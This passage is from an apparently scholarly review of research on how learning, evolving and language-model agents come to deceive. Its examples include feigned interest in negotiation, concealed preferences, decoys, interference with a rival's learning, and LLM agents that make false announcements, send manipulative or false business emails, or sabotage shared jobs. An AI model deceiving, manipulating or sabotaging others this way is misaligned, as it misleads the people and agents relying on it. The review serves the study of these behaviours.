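Agents can also come to mislead others when they are rewarded only for succeeding at the task. Researchers have described several such cases, but agents learned to deceive by trial and error in only some of them. In others, simulated evolution favoured deception, or a program computed a deceptive strategy from a full description of the game.

### Robots that hide food from each other

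Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, simulated robots that look for food in a square arena three metres on each side. A food source and a poison source stand near opposite corners. Both give off red light, and a robot can tell them apart only at close range. It gains a point for each moment it spends at the food and loses one for each moment at the poison. It can switch on a blue light, which the other robots can see, without losing points. At most eight of the ten robots in a group can feed at once, so a robot that reveals where the food is risks losing its place there.

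These robots evolve rather than learn from experience. Each robot's genes set the strengths of the 30 connections in its small neural network, and these strengths stay fixed for life. After each generation, the simulation selects robots by score, then recombines and mutates their genes to make the next generation. Genes that raise the score become more common, much as Q-learning makes rewarded actions more common.

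Floreano and colleagues evolved 100 groups of ten robots for 500 generations, with 20 runs under each of four conditions. The conditions varied whether the robots in a group were genetically identical or unrelated, and whether selection favoured the best individuals or the best groups. In three of the four conditions, groups with blue lights scored higher than groups without them. In one of those three, identical robots under group selection evolved to light up near the food in 12 of the 20 runs and near the poison in the other 8.

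Unrelated robots that competed as individuals were the exception. In all 20 runs, they tended to light up when they were far from the food, and their groups scored worse than groups without lights. Since the arena and the lights were the same in every condition, competition between unrelated robots is a good explanation for the difference.

The robots still moved towards blue light in 17 of those 20 runs, even though it was now a poor guide to food. Floreano and colleagues suggest that this attraction is left over from an earlier stage. At first, robots flashed at random, but they gathered at the food, so blue light was more common there and approaching it helped them find food. Once robots had evolved this habit, a robot could exploit it by lighting up away from the food. In the last 200 generations, the attraction to blue light weakened.

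Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, studied this competitive condition in more detail, again with 100 groups, 500 generations and 20 runs. They measured how well the direction of blue light predicted the direction of the food, on a scale from 0 (no use) to 1 (a perfectly consistent guide). For comparison, they also ran robots that had to flash at random half the time. These robots could not conceal anything, so the blue light around the food kept revealing its location.

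When flashing could evolve, the information in the light rose to about 0.12 by generation 16, as robots got better at finding food, and then fell steeply until about generation 46. From generation 52 on, robots were much less likely to light up near the food than near the poison. But the information never reached zero. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never lit up near the food, while 11.2% lit up there more than half the time.

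Mitri and colleagues explain that concealment loses its advantage as it spreads. When most robots light up at the food, others follow the light and crowd around it. As more robots go dark, the light becomes a worse guide to food, and robots evolve to follow it less. A robot that still lights up then loses very little, so selection against lighting up becomes too weak to eliminate it.

Mutation also keeps producing new robots that light up. To see how much this mattered, the researchers cut the mutation rate to a hundredth its usual value for the last 250 generations. Lighting near the food fell only from 12% of the time to 8%. The light remained as informative as before, because the robots had also become better foragers and more of them gathered at the food. The small drop suggests that weak selection matters more than the supply of new mutations.

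### Signals of need and strength

The biologist John Maynard Smith devised the Sir Philip Sidney game to show how honest signals could evolve. One animal, the donor, has some water. Another, the beneficiary, may be thirsty, but only it knows whether it is. The beneficiary can signal, incurring a penalty of $c$, or stay silent. The donor then gives the water or keeps it.

A donor survives for certain if it keeps the water, and with probability $U$ if it gives the water away. A beneficiary that gets the water survives. Without it, a thirsty beneficiary dies, and one that isn't thirsty survives with probability $V$. Because the two animals are relatives, each one's payoff is its own survival (less any signal cost) plus $r$ times the other's, where $r$ measures how closely related they are.

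In *Maynard Smith revisited*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2025) trained pairs of Q-learners on this game for 500 rounds, with 1,000 pairs per setting. The beneficiary could choose silence, a weak signal costing 0.25 or a strong one costing 0.75. The table shows how often each agent learned the strategy the researchers expected.

| $r$ | $U$ | $V$ | Beneficiary never signals | Donor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
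| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 83.3% | always keeps: 97.1% |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 46.1% | always gives: 94.6% |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 82.4% | always gives: 48.2% |

Honest signalling mostly did not emerge. The beneficiary usually learned to stay silent, and the donor gave or kept the water depending on the payoffs. If $p$ is the probability of thirst, a donor facing a silent beneficiary does better to give when

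$$r > \frac{1-U}{1-V+pV}$$

In the last row of the table, the donor often alternated between giving and keeping. One reason is that when the beneficiary isn't thirsty, giving is worth only 0.175 more than keeping, compared with 0.62 in the row above.

However, the experiment cannot show whether signals would stay honest, because each beneficiary was either always thirsty or never thirsty, which left no change in thirst to signal. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi conclude that the beneficiary never has a reason to signal, but they compare signalling with silence while holding the donor's action fixed. If the donor gives water only to animals that signal, signalling changes the donor's action, and the beneficiary may do better by signalling.

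To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, let $r = 0.5$ and $U = V = 0.8$, and suppose the beneficiary is thirsty half the time and the donor gives only when it receives a signal.

- A thirsty beneficiary gets $1.4 - c$ by signalling and 0.5 by staying silent, so it signals if $c$ is below 0.9.
- A beneficiary that isn't thirsty gets $1.4 - c$ by signalling and 1.3 by staying silent, so it lies if $c$ is below 0.1.
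- A donor that sees an honest signal gets $1.3 - 0.5c$ by giving and 1 by keeping, so it gives if $c$ is below 0.6.

Signals are therefore honest when the signal cost is between 0.1 and 0.6. Below 0.1, the beneficiary gains by faking thirst. Both animals would still do slightly better if the donor always gave and the beneficiary never signalled. At a signal cost of 0.25, the beneficiary would average 1.4 instead of 1.225, and the donor 1.3 instead of about 1.29. This supports Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi's broader point that honest signalling is not the best outcome of the game. But a test of lying would need thirst to vary from round to round.

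Agents can also send false signals about their strength. *Social structure, opportunistic punishment and the evolution of honest signaling* (Clark and Kimbrough, 2017) simulates 3,000 agents in three castes that fight over one another's resources. A weak agent can scare off rivals by signalling that it is strong, and a strong agent can signal that it is weak to lure rivals into fights they will lose. A loser forfeits more if its signal was false. For example, a middle-caste winner takes 50% of an honest loser's resources and 75% of a dishonest one's.

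In Clark and Kimbrough's simulation, 85% of the agents were liars at the start. When an agent ran out of resources, a new one replaced it and copied the signalling strategy of a richer member of its caste. Lying eventually disappeared under severe punishment but persisted under somewhat milder punishment, at rates that differed between castes. Agents gained resources by winning fights and received no reward for lying itself. But Clark and Kimbrough supplied the possible lies in advance, so the simulation shows which strategies spread, not whether agents would invent them.

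### Feigned interest in negotiation

In one of the most cited examples of learned deception, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (*Deal or No Deal?*, 2017) trained agents to bargain in English. Two agents divide five to seven items, made up of books, hats and balls. Each agent is given its own point values for the items, which add up to 10, but not the other agent's. If they don't agree on a division, both get nothing.

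The agents first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. Then an agent negotiated with a copy of the imitation model in 4,086 simulated conversations, and reinforcement learning made its messages more or less likely depending on its final score. The copy stayed fixed because when both agents kept learning, their messages drifted away from human language.

Lewis and colleagues also tried planning. Before each message, the agent drafted 10 candidates, simulated the rest of the conversation five times for each, and sent the one with the best average result. The table gives the agent's average score followed by the opponent's, with failed negotiations counted as zero.

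| Agent | Against the imitation model | Against people | Deals reached with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 to 5.5 | 4.7 to 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 to 4.2 | 4.3 to 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Planning | 7.3 to 5.1 | 5.2 to 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Both | 8.3 to 4.2 | 4.6 to 4.2 | 57.2% |

Reinforcement learning helped a lot against the imitation model, which was also the agent's training partner. Against people, it lowered the average score slightly, because fewer negotiations ended in a deal. The agent with both methods did better than the people it faced, but more than two in five of its negotiations failed.

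Lewis and colleagues report that agents sometimes pretended to want an item that was worthless to them, so that they could give it up later as a concession. In an invented example, an agent and its partner divide one book, two hats and three balls. The agent values the book at 4, each ball at 2 and the hats at nothing. Its partner values the book at 4, each hat at 3 and the balls at nothing. If the agent starts by demanding the hats, it can offer to give them up in return for the book. If the partner accepts, the agent gets the book and balls, for 10 points, and the partner gets the hats, for 6. Without the pretence, the partner might have got the book and scored 10, leaving the agent with 6.

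The evidence that this happened is thin. Lewis and colleagues describe the feints with a single example and don't count them. An agent with poor English might ask for a worthless item by mistake and later drop the request, which would look the same. Some feints could come from the human negotiations, although Lewis and colleagues say that people were generally honest in them. It would help to know how often each of the four agents asked for worthless items and then conceded them. If reinforcement learning taught feinting, the agent trained with it should do this more often than the imitation model.

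It is also unclear whether the feints came from learning or planning. Lewis and colleagues point out that a deceptive message might be unlikely under the imitation model but lead to a high score, and planning can find such messages without further training. The survey *AI Deception* later described the feints as the system's "deceptive plan", which is a strong conclusion to draw from one example. Newer work does suggest that rewarding profit can reduce honesty. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) found that language models fine-tuned on bargaining profits became better negotiators but less honest.

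### A buyer that hides its preferences

Agents can mislead without sending any messages. Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023) analysed a game between a buyer and a seller in *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*. The buyer first walks to an apple or an orange and eats it, earning a reward equal to how much it likes the fruit minus the distance walked. The seller sees this choice and sets a price for each fruit, and the buyer then buys one. The buyer's preferences for the two fruits add up to 10, as do the two distances and the two prices.

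The agents differ in how much theory of mind they have. A naive buyer takes whichever fruit is best right now. A trusting seller assumes the buyer is naive and infers its preferences from its choice. A scheming buyer anticipates the trusting seller's reasoning, and a sceptical seller anticipates the scheming buyer.

Suppose the apple is 1 step away and the orange 9 steps, and the buyer likes the apple 0.5 and the orange 9.5. A naive buyer walks to the orange. Only a buyer that likes the orange at least 9 would do that, so the trusting seller charges 9 for it. If the buyer takes the apple instead, the seller learns only that it likes the apple at least 1. At an apple price of $m$, the seller's expected revenue is then

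$$\frac{m(10-m) + (10-m)(m-1)}{9}$$

which is highest at $m = 5.25$, so the orange costs 4.75. The sceptical seller realises that a scheming buyer takes the nearby apple whatever its preferences, learns nothing from the choice, and charges 5 for each fruit. (Alon and colleagues also give their buyers some randomness, which this example leaves out.)

| Buyer and seller | First fruit | Gain from it | Price of the orange | Gain from buying it | Total |
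|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, trusting | orange | 0.5 | 9 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Scheming, trusting | apple | −0.5 | 4.75 | 4.75 | 4.25 |
| Scheming, sceptical | apple | −0.5 | 5 | 4.5 | 4 |

The buyer loses one point at first through the ruse but later gains several times as much. Scepticism doesn't help the seller much in this part of the game. Averaged over all possible preferences, the seller earns about 5.41 from naive buyers, 4.99 from scheming buyers that it trusts and 5 from scheming buyers that it distrusts. A sceptical seller avoids drawing false conclusions, but it can't recover the information that the buyer has withheld.

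In the full model, the scheming buyer also conceals its preferences when the distances are less extreme. If the apple is 7 steps away, the buyer is more likely than not to take it only when it values the apple at about 7.5 or more, so the seller underestimates how much it wants apples. Alon and colleagues measured concealment by the mutual information between the buyer's choice and its preferences, which is how much the choice reveals about them on average. Mutual information was significantly lower for the scheming buyer than for the naive one, especially when one fruit was close.

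They also modelled a buyer that anticipates the sceptical seller. This buyer has few new ways to deceive and mostly behaves like the scheming buyer, because revealing a preference would lead the seller to raise the price sharply. More theory of mind can backfire. A sceptical seller disregards honest information from a naive buyer. In related work on a repeated game, misplaced suspicion led agents to stop trusting each other and lose reward.

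All of these strategies come from planning. The designers gave each agent a model of its opponent, which it used to calculate its best action. The seller is sceptical even though it has never met a dishonest buyer. Alon and colleagues stress that the agents maximise ordinary reward, with no bonus for hiding anything, and that theory of mind leads to deception only when the agents' interests conflict. But the designers built in the theory of mind, so the work doesn't show that agents would develop it themselves.

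A Q-learner might find the same ruse without it. After many games against a trusting seller, it could learn that walking to the apple tends to lower the price of oranges. Alon and colleagues did not test this because their buyer and seller meet only once.

### Decoys that pay for themselves

In *Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games* (Pan, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a defender guards one of two sites on a 4-by-4 grid against an attacker that doesn't know which site is real. Both players know that site A is real with probability 0.2 and site B with probability 0.8. At each step, the attacker moves and the defender adds a unit of resources to one site, where the attacker can see it. The defender gets one point for each unit at the real site and none for a unit at the decoy, and loses 25 points if the attacker reaches the real site. The defender therefore gives up a point by adding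 a unit to the decoy, and benefits only if doing so changes what the attacker does.

Pan and colleagues computed an equilibrium by linear programming, a standard method for finding the best solution under a set of constraints. The defender begins with a gamble. If A is real, it puts its first unit at A with probability 0.71. If B is real, it still puts its first unit at A with probability 0.16. After seeing a unit at A, the attacker's probability that A is real rises from 0.2 to

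$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.71}{0.2 \times 0.71 + 0.8 \times 0.16} \approx 0.53$$

On one path through the game, the defender then keeps adding to A regardless of which site is real, so the attacker learns nothing more. When the attacker must choose between the sites, the odds are 0.53 to 0.47, and either choice leaves the defender with an expected score of about −9.6, so the attacker has no reason to prefer one over the other.

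The defender scores −16.68 on average. If the attacker knew which site was real, the defender would score −20.6, so keeping the site secret improves its score by 3.92 points, or 19%. A defender that always put its resources at the real site would reveal that site with its first unit, and would again score −20.6 once the attacker exploited this.

As in the war game, the attacker acts sensibly on known odds, so this would not count as deception by the standard of Ahmadi and colleagues.

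The players in this game are also not learners, and a learner might struggle to find the equilibrium. Against the computed attacker, honest allocation scores −16.68, the same as the equilibrium strategy, and even putting everything on the decoy scores −16.88. A defender learning by trial and error against that attacker would find almost no difference between its options. Honest allocation lowers the defender's score only when the attacker starts to exploit it, so both sides would probably have to keep learning for decoys to emerge.

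### Influencing what a rival learns

An agent can also mislead a rival by interfering with its learning. The most direct way is to pay it. In some multi-agent systems, agents can give one another rewards, so that agent $j$ learns from

$$r_j = r_j^{\text{env}} + \sum_{i \neq j} g_{ij}$$

where $r_j^{\text{env}}$ is the reward from the environment and $g_{ij}$ is what agent $i$ gives it. Such gifts can help groups avoid overharvesting. Chelărescu points out that the experiments behind this result mostly used agents with identical or very similar policies, and asks what would happen if one agent competed with the rest.

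In Chelărescu's Harvest example, an agent with an unlimited supply of gifts could reward the others for exploring less and keep most of the apples for itself. Suppose a gatherer earns 0.1 apples a step in a poor southern patch and has never visited a northern patch that would give it 0.3. A gift worth 0.02 for each step it stays in the south raises its reward to 0.12. Q-learning then strengthens its preference for the south, and its estimate for the unexplored north stays low. The giver keeps the northern patch in exchange for gifts worth a fifteenth of what the patch yields.

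The risk is greater when gifts don't reduce the giver's own reward, because almost any manipulation is then worth trying. When they do, the giver has to gain more from the rival's absence than it gives away, as it does here. The gatherer can also escape by exploring, since a few random trips north would show it what it was missing. Chelărescu did not test the scenario, so it remains a hypothesis about what learners might do.

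In *The Deceptive Bandit Problem*, Tang, Abdelgalil and Poveda (2026) prove that one player can distort another's learning without paying it or altering its measurements. In a bandit problem, a learner sees only the cost of the action it has just tried. To find out which way to adjust, it can add a small random nudge to its action and check whether the cost rises or falls. If a rival gets even a noisy reading of the nudge in time, the rival can shift its own action in step with the nudge, and the learner will mistake the effect of the rival's shift for the effect of its own nudge.

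The simplest case has one number per player. Player 1 plays $x_1 + \delta\mu$, where $\mu$ is randomly $+1$ or $-1$ and $\delta$ is small. Player 2 has seen $\mu$ and plays $x_2 + c\delta\mu$. Player 1's cost is then approximately

$$J_1 + \delta\mu\frac{\partial J_1}{\partial x_1} + c\,\delta\mu\frac{\partial J_1}{\partial x_2}$$

Player 1 estimates its slope by multiplying the cost it sees by $\mu/\delta$ and averaging over many rounds. Because $\mu$ averages to zero and $\mu^2 = 1$, the estimate comes out as

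$$\frac{\partial J_1}{\partial x_1} + c\,\frac{\partial J_1}{\partial x_2}$$

Player 1 needs only the first term. The second comes from player 2's movements, and making the nudges smaller doesn't remove it.

Tang and colleagues tested this in a simulated game where two players each choose how much of two shared resources to use. A player's penalty rises as it uses more, and is higher for a resource the other player is also using heavily. Player 2 got a noisy reading of player 1's nudges 75% of the time and used a gain of $c = 0.8$, for an average strength of 0.6.

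On one resource, player 1's cost is $x_1^2 + x_1x_2 - 4x_1$, plus a penalty for heavy use. Without the penalty, the true slope of this cost in $x_1$ is $2x_1 + x_2 - 4$. The manipulation adds $0.6x_1$ to this slope, so player 1 behaves as though using the resource cost more than it does. Player 1's use fell from 0.67 to about 0.48, while player 2's rose from 2.67 to about 2.76. On the other resource, player 1's use fell from 2 to about 1.44 and player 2's rose from 1 to about 1.26. Player 2's total cost fell by about 1.15 and, by the same formulas, player 1's rose by about 0.8.

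The mathematical results apply beyond this example. If the gain is small enough, both players still settle close to a shifted equilibrium, at the same rate as without deception. Player 2 can profit only if each player's cost depends on what the other does and if its reading is correlated with the nudge in the same round.

The researchers wrote Player 2's rule for this trick, so Player 2 did not learn it. But a learner with access to the leak might well find it, because it would have only one number to adjust and could tell from its own costs whether a change had helped. A gatherer in an orchard could do something similar if it could tell when a rival was exploring. It could crowd every new patch the rival tried and so teach the rival that new patches are never worth a visit.

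## Whether scarcity increases deception

None of the deception experiments so far compared abundant resources with scarce ones. The evolving robots that stopped lighting up near food always had eight feeding places for ten robots, and the negotiating agents in Lewis and colleagues' study always had five to seven items to divide. Scarcity makes agents in Gathering tag each other more, but this does not show that it also makes agents lie more, because an agent that can remove a rival may have little reason to mislead it.

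The claim that scarcity increases deception means that agents trained with less of a resource per agent will mislead one another more often than the same kind of agents trained in the same game with more.

### What would test the claim

A researcher could adapt the design Leibo and colleagues used for tagging, training separate groups with the same algorithm, map and number of agents and changing only how fast the apples regrow. The game would need some way to mislead, such as a signal or a patch that only some agents know about. The researcher would also have to count deceptive acts separately from attacks, and measure them per opportunity, because agents may travel further and meet more rivals when apples are scarce.

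A version of this test could use the robots of Floreano and colleagues, which evolve rather than learn. If the food had room for all ten robots, a robot that revealed it would lose nothing, so concealment should not evolve. If there were room for only four, concealment should evolve more readily than it did with room for eight.

Nobody appears to have tested whether scarcity increases deception in agents trained by reinforcement learning. In 2026, some researchers varied the supply of resources for learning agents but didn't measure deception. Others gave language models a chance to lie in a resource game, but the models played from written instructions and did not learn from reward in the game.

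Scarcity is also easy to confuse with competition. Scarcity depends on how much there is for each agent, while competition depends on how many rivals an agent has and whether it gains when they lose. The difference matters in the invented orchard from earlier, where an agent can gather at most 0.2 apples a step. Suppose a misled rival wanders off and gathers nothing, and the other agents share what grows.

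| Orchard | Each agent's harvest if all are honest | Liar's harvest after misleading one rival | Liar's harvest after misleading every rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 agents, 0.2 apples a step | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 4 agents, 0.4 apples a step | 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.2 |
| 4 agents, 0.8 apples a step | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Apples are equally scarce in an orchard that grows 0.2 apples a step for two agents and one that grows 0.4 for four, since both grow 0.1 per agent. But misleading one rival is worth three times as much with two agents, because with four the three remaining agents share the benefit. A false signal that fools every rival is worth the same in both orchards, unlike a tag, which removes one rival at a time. With 0.8 apples a step, lying gains nothing. So halving the supply and doubling the number of agents are different experiments, even though both halve the apples per agent.

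### Learning to share a limited capacity

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, varied supply directly. Seven small language models (124 million to 410 million parameters) repeatedly decided whether to use a shared resource that could serve only 1 to 6 of them at a time. If no more agents tried than the resource could serve, those that tried scored +1 and those that held back scored −1. If too many tried, the scores were reversed.

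Each model saw how many agents had tried in recent rounds and predicted the next number. A program turned the prediction into $p_{\text{LLM}}$, the probability that demand would stay within capacity. The agent then tried to use the resource with probability

$$p_{\text{eff}} = p\,p_{\text{LLM}} + (1-p)(1-p_{\text{LLM}})$$

where $p$ is the agent's disposition. An agent with $p = 1$ follows the forecast, and one with $p = 0$ does the opposite. For example, if the forecast gives a 0.3 chance that there will be room, an agent with $p = 0.83$ tries with probability 0.37 and an agent with $p = 0$ tries with probability 0.7. Learning changed only $p$, through small random adjustments, and left the language models' weights alone.

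When the resource could serve fewer than about half of the agents, groups of learning agents overloaded it more often than agents that flipped coins. When it could serve more than half, groups that had both varied models and learning came close to eliminating overload. In the most elaborate version, agents could also sense one another's dispositions and form factions. With 15 agents, these abilities lowered the overload rate by 11.9 percentage points when there was room for 40% of them, and raised it by 8.9 points when there was room for 67%.

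At the scarcest setting, where there is only one slot, the groups with factions overloaded it 91.5% of the time. Seven coin-flippers would overload it about 26% of the time, since each tries with probability $C/7$, where $C$ is the capacity. The comparison favours the coin-flippers because their probability depends on the true capacity, while the learners never see the capacity and only get a forecast that a program has scored against it.

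Johnson notes that some individuals did very well amid this collective failure. In the groups with factions, agents that tended to follow their forecasts won 84.2% of rounds when there was only one slot. An agent can win an overloaded round only by holding back, so these agents must have won mostly by staying away from the resource, which they did in at least three rounds out of four.

The agents couldn't send signals, and they could observe only total demand and, in one version, the factions about one another. The experiment therefore can't show whether learners deceive more when supply is low, though it does show that the effect of learning on a group can depend on supply.

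### A negotiator that had never met a rival

Agents have more opportunity to mislead a rival when they negotiate. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra et al., 2026) simulates a freight market in which shippers hire carriers to move goods. Every shipper bargains over price with every carrier simultaneously, for up to 12 turns. A matching procedure then pairs shippers with carriers, and shippers prefer the lowest price they have agreed. A carrier can therefore agree a price and still lose the shipment to a cheaper rival.

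Nine negotiating strategies competed on each side. To create scarcity, the researchers removed two strategies from one side, rotating through all 36 possible pairs so that no strategy had an advantage. Two of the strategies were trained with reinforcement learning. One trained against a single opponent at a time and was rewarded only for closing a deal at a good price. The other trained alongside one or two rivals and got its full reward only if it won the match.

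| Carrier's strategy | Match rate, balanced market | Match rate, carriers scarce | Match rate, shippers scarce | Average margin, shippers scarce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner trained without rivals | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.16 | $40.80 |
| Learner trained with rivals | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.92 | $36.40 |
| Simplest hand-written rules | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.94 | −$62.10 |

When shippers were scarce, the learner trained without rivals lost most of its business. During its training, no shipper had ever agreed a price with it and then chosen someone else. The hand-written rules, which needed no training, kept their match rate just as steady as the learner trained with rivals did. The result is therefore not clear evidence in favour of training with rivals.

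The learner trained without rivals matched less often but earned roughly $250 on each shipment it won, against about $40 for the other learner. Its average earnings were slightly higher, though the difference is well within the margin of error. The learner trained with rivals couldn't learn to hold out for more when its other negotiations were going well, because the input describing them never changed during training. As a shipper, it opened at about 94% of the most it was allowed to pay, and the other side accepted at once.

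This tournament comes closer to testing the claim than Johnson's game does, but it leaves two gaps. The researchers froze every policy before the tournament and didn't train either learner at different levels of supply, so the results show how fixed policies cope with scarcity, not what agents would learn from it. The researchers also didn't measure deception. The agents exchanged only prices, and the rules stopped them from going outside a permitted range or retracting a concession. An opening price can still mislead the other side about an agent's limit, and the difference between the two would be simple to compare across supply levels.

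Work on training language models to bargain doesn't show whether scarcity increases deception either. The car-selling models of Miceli-Barone and colleagues became less honest when trained on profit, but that is evidence about the effect of the reward, not the number of cars or buyers.

### Announced attacks and actual ones

The agents in the next few experiments are language models with no training on the game. If one lies more when supplies run low, that shows how it responds to a situation it reads about. Its habits may come from stories, business emails or training as a helpful assistant, so they are weak evidence of what an agent would learn from reward alone.

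Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, put 20 copies of OpenAI's GPT-5 mini in a strategy game about sustainability. Each agent starts with 5 blocks of polluting industry, 10 of green industry and 5 units of military force. An agent that attacks a weaker neighbour loses as many units as the neighbour had and can steal up to one industry block for each unit it has left. An agent that attacks with 8 units against 5, for example, keeps 3 and can steal 3 blocks. Polluting industry uses up a shared biosphere, and so does any military force beyond what green industry can offset. If the biosphere runs out, everyone loses.

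The researchers also misled the agents by telling them that green industry could restore the biosphere, which it couldn't.

In most versions, each agent announces whom it will attack next turn, if anyone. A lie is an announcement that doesn't match what the agent then does. Across roughly 18,700 pairs of announcements and actions, agents lied 44% of the time when they had no instructions about lying and 65% of the time when their instructions allowed it. Most of the increase came from announcing one target and attacking another, which rose from 17% to 34% of announcements. Promises of peace followed by an attack made up about 2% of announcements at most.

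These figures probably overstate deception because they include agents that changed their minds. An agent that announces an attack on a neighbour may sensibly drop the plan after seeing the neighbour arm itself. Asking agents to record a private plan along with the public announcement would separate these cases from lies, since only a lying agent's plan would differ from its announcement.

Averaged over all levels of supply, letting agents see their neighbours' stocks nearly tripled the number of attacks. This comparison measures the effect of information on attacks, so it does not show whether scarcity increases deception. Games also lasted longer when agents could see these stocks, so some of the extra attacks reflect extra turns.

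Bhandary and colleagues varied supply, using six starting sizes for the biosphere from 1,000 to 10,000. But they measured lying mainly at 6,000, 8,000 and 10,000, because many of the worlds with smaller biospheres collapsed early. At the start of the game, 20 agents with 5 polluting blocks each use up 100 units of biosphere a turn. At that rate they would use 4,000 units over the 40 turns, so all three of the larger worlds could outlast the game. The pattern of lying was similar in all three, which isn't surprising, since the agents couldn't see how much biosphere was left.

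A smaller follow-up tests the effect of scarcity more directly. Bhandary and colleagues compared starting biosphere sizes of 2,000 and 10,000, with and without telling agents how much biosphere remained, and ran each version five times. The worlds that started at 2,000 all collapsed, and the others all survived. Agents lied 65% to 70% of the time. Bhandary and colleagues do not report separate rates for the two starting sizes, but if that range covers both, the rates differed by at most five percentage points.

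Telling agents about the biosphere also reduced the number of attacks in the poor world from 284 to 223. In the rich world, informed agents preserved 57% of the biosphere instead of 73%, perhaps because they could see that there was plenty left. The paper's introduction describes less depletion and less lying after disclosure, which doesn't match these results. Disclosure also changed the kind of lie agents told, regardless of supply. In both worlds, they made more empty threats and attacked fewer unannounced targets.

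### Low stock and dishonest emails

The most detailed evidence that scarcity increases deception comes from a simulated business. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) analyses 2,583 emails between language models in Vending-Bench Arena, from 20 runs and 13 models. In each run, usually four models each operate a vending-machine business at the same location for a simulated year, and each tries to maximise its profit. The models can email one another and trade money or products.

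A language model sorted the emails, and a program checked their factual claims against the simulator's records. Li and colleagues call an email misaligned if it contains a false factual claim, manipulation, a threat, or a proposal to fix prices or divide up customers. Overall, 12.6% of the emails were misaligned, and every run had some. False factual claims accounted for about 65% of the misaligned emails.

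Li and colleagues then tested whether agents sent more misaligned emails when their stock was low, meaning in the bottom quarter for that run just before the email was sent. The odds of a misaligned email were 1.58 times as high when stock was low. The percentage of misaligned emails rises by a smaller factor than the odds. For example, if 12% of emails from well-stocked agents were misaligned, the figure for agents with little stock would be about 18%.

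The estimate depends on who does the sorting and what they count.

| Emails counted | Odds ratio for low stock | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All misaligned emails, original judge | 1.58 | 1.09 to 2.29 |
| All misaligned emails, Gemini 3.5 Flash as judge | 1.36 | 0.94 to 1.97 |
| All misaligned emails, GPT-5.6 Terra as judge | 1.31 | 0.90 to 1.92 |
| Only emails that all three judges flagged | 1.10 | 0.71 to 1.70 |
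| False factual claims only, original judge | 1.07 | 0.70 to 1.63 |
| Manipulation only, original judge | 8.61 | 2.60 to 39.15 |
| Collusion and threats only, original judge | 0.86 | 0.31 to 2.35 |

An odds ratio of 1 means no association, and only the odds ratios of 1.58 and 8.61 have intervals that exclude 1. The effect has the same direction with all three judges, but it is smaller with either replacement judge and nearly disappears among the emails that all three flagged.

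The split by type matters more for deception. False factual claims, the type of email closest to a lie, were hardly more common when stock was low. Manipulation accounts for most of the association with low stock. Li and colleagues define it as using pressure, an imbalance of power, or framing that misleads without being provably false. Judges agreed least on this category, and at most about 46 of the 325 misaligned emails fall into it, which is why the interval is so wide.

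Artificial urgency is one example of manipulation, but an agent with empty shelves has good reason to write urgently. The original judge sorted emails by their text, so it may have mistaken real urgency for a tactic. Nobody has tested this. Having the judge reread the emails it labeled manipulative alongside the sender's stock records would help.

The false claims may not have been attempts to deceive. For 131 emails with false claims, Li and colleagues could audit a summary of the sender's reasoning, and the original judge found no stated intention to mislead in any of them. Replacement judges found one in 4 of 127 emails and 5 of 105. A summary can leave out an intention, so the true number may be higher. But 137 of the false claims were about payments, which the agents could have checked, and in 73% of these cases the agent had looked at its bank records within the previous simulated day.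 Careless bookkeeping would explain many of these claims. Another 69 emails looked harmless but came from agents whose reasoning showed that they knew they were misrepresenting something.

Agents were not assigned to low or high stock at random, so something else could also explain the association with low stock. For example, an agent that manages its business badly might both run out of products and write careless emails. Li and colleagues partly address this by comparing each agent with itself at other times, which gives an odds ratio of 1.51. Misaligned emails were also more common early in the year, when a new business may well be short of stock, but the estimate was 1.58 after adjusting for time.

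Scarcity has a narrower meaning here than in Gathering. Each agent could order more products from outside suppliers, so low stock means that one business was short of products, not that a shared resource was running out. Competition also matters separately from stock. An agent whose last five received emails included a misaligned one from a particular rival was more likely to send one back (odds ratio 1.65). This association held up in every check, so it is firmer than the one for low stock.

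Vending-Bench Arena belongs to Andon Labs, a company that employs one of the study's four authors. The company doesn't distribute the simulation publicly, so repeating the study requires its permission. It also runs a single-agent version, in which models earned an average of $3,076, compared with $1,447 in the Arena. That comparison can't show whether competition increases lying, because an agent on its own has no rival to lie to.

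### Fewer jobs and more food

Two other simulations changed supply on purpose, and neither supports the claim that scarcity increases deception. In *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026), five small language models use energy with every word they generate and earn it back by answering exam questions, or "jobs", worth 200, 500 or 800 energy. An agent that runs out of energy shuts down unless another agent donates some. Before each round, agents recommend actions to one another. The game has a competitive version, in which each agent should maximise its own energy, and a cooperative version, in which each should maximise the group's.

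Cutting the number of jobs from 12 to 6 a day was expected to make the agents struggle, but the results were mixed. In the competitive version, the three smallest models still survived all 30 rounds. Average survival fell from 14.0 to 9.2 rounds for one of the two larger models and rose from 5.2 to 7.2 for the other. With only five runs per setting, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

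The competitive version may not have created much of a shortage. Each agent can do only one job a day, so six jobs are enough for all five agents. Agents compete mainly for the best-paid jobs, and there were two of these a day instead of four. Agents still chose the same job more often, with 17.2 clashes per run instead of 12.8. With only three jobs, some agents would have to share or go without.

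In a separate test, Hansen and colleagues let agents spend 10 energy to make a job worthless. Only one model did so, four times in total, all in the competitive version. Sabotage used up the agent's turn, and a rival's loss didn't directly help the agent reach its goal of maximising its own energy. This test used the normal 12 jobs, so it doesn't show whether scarcity would have made sabotage more common.

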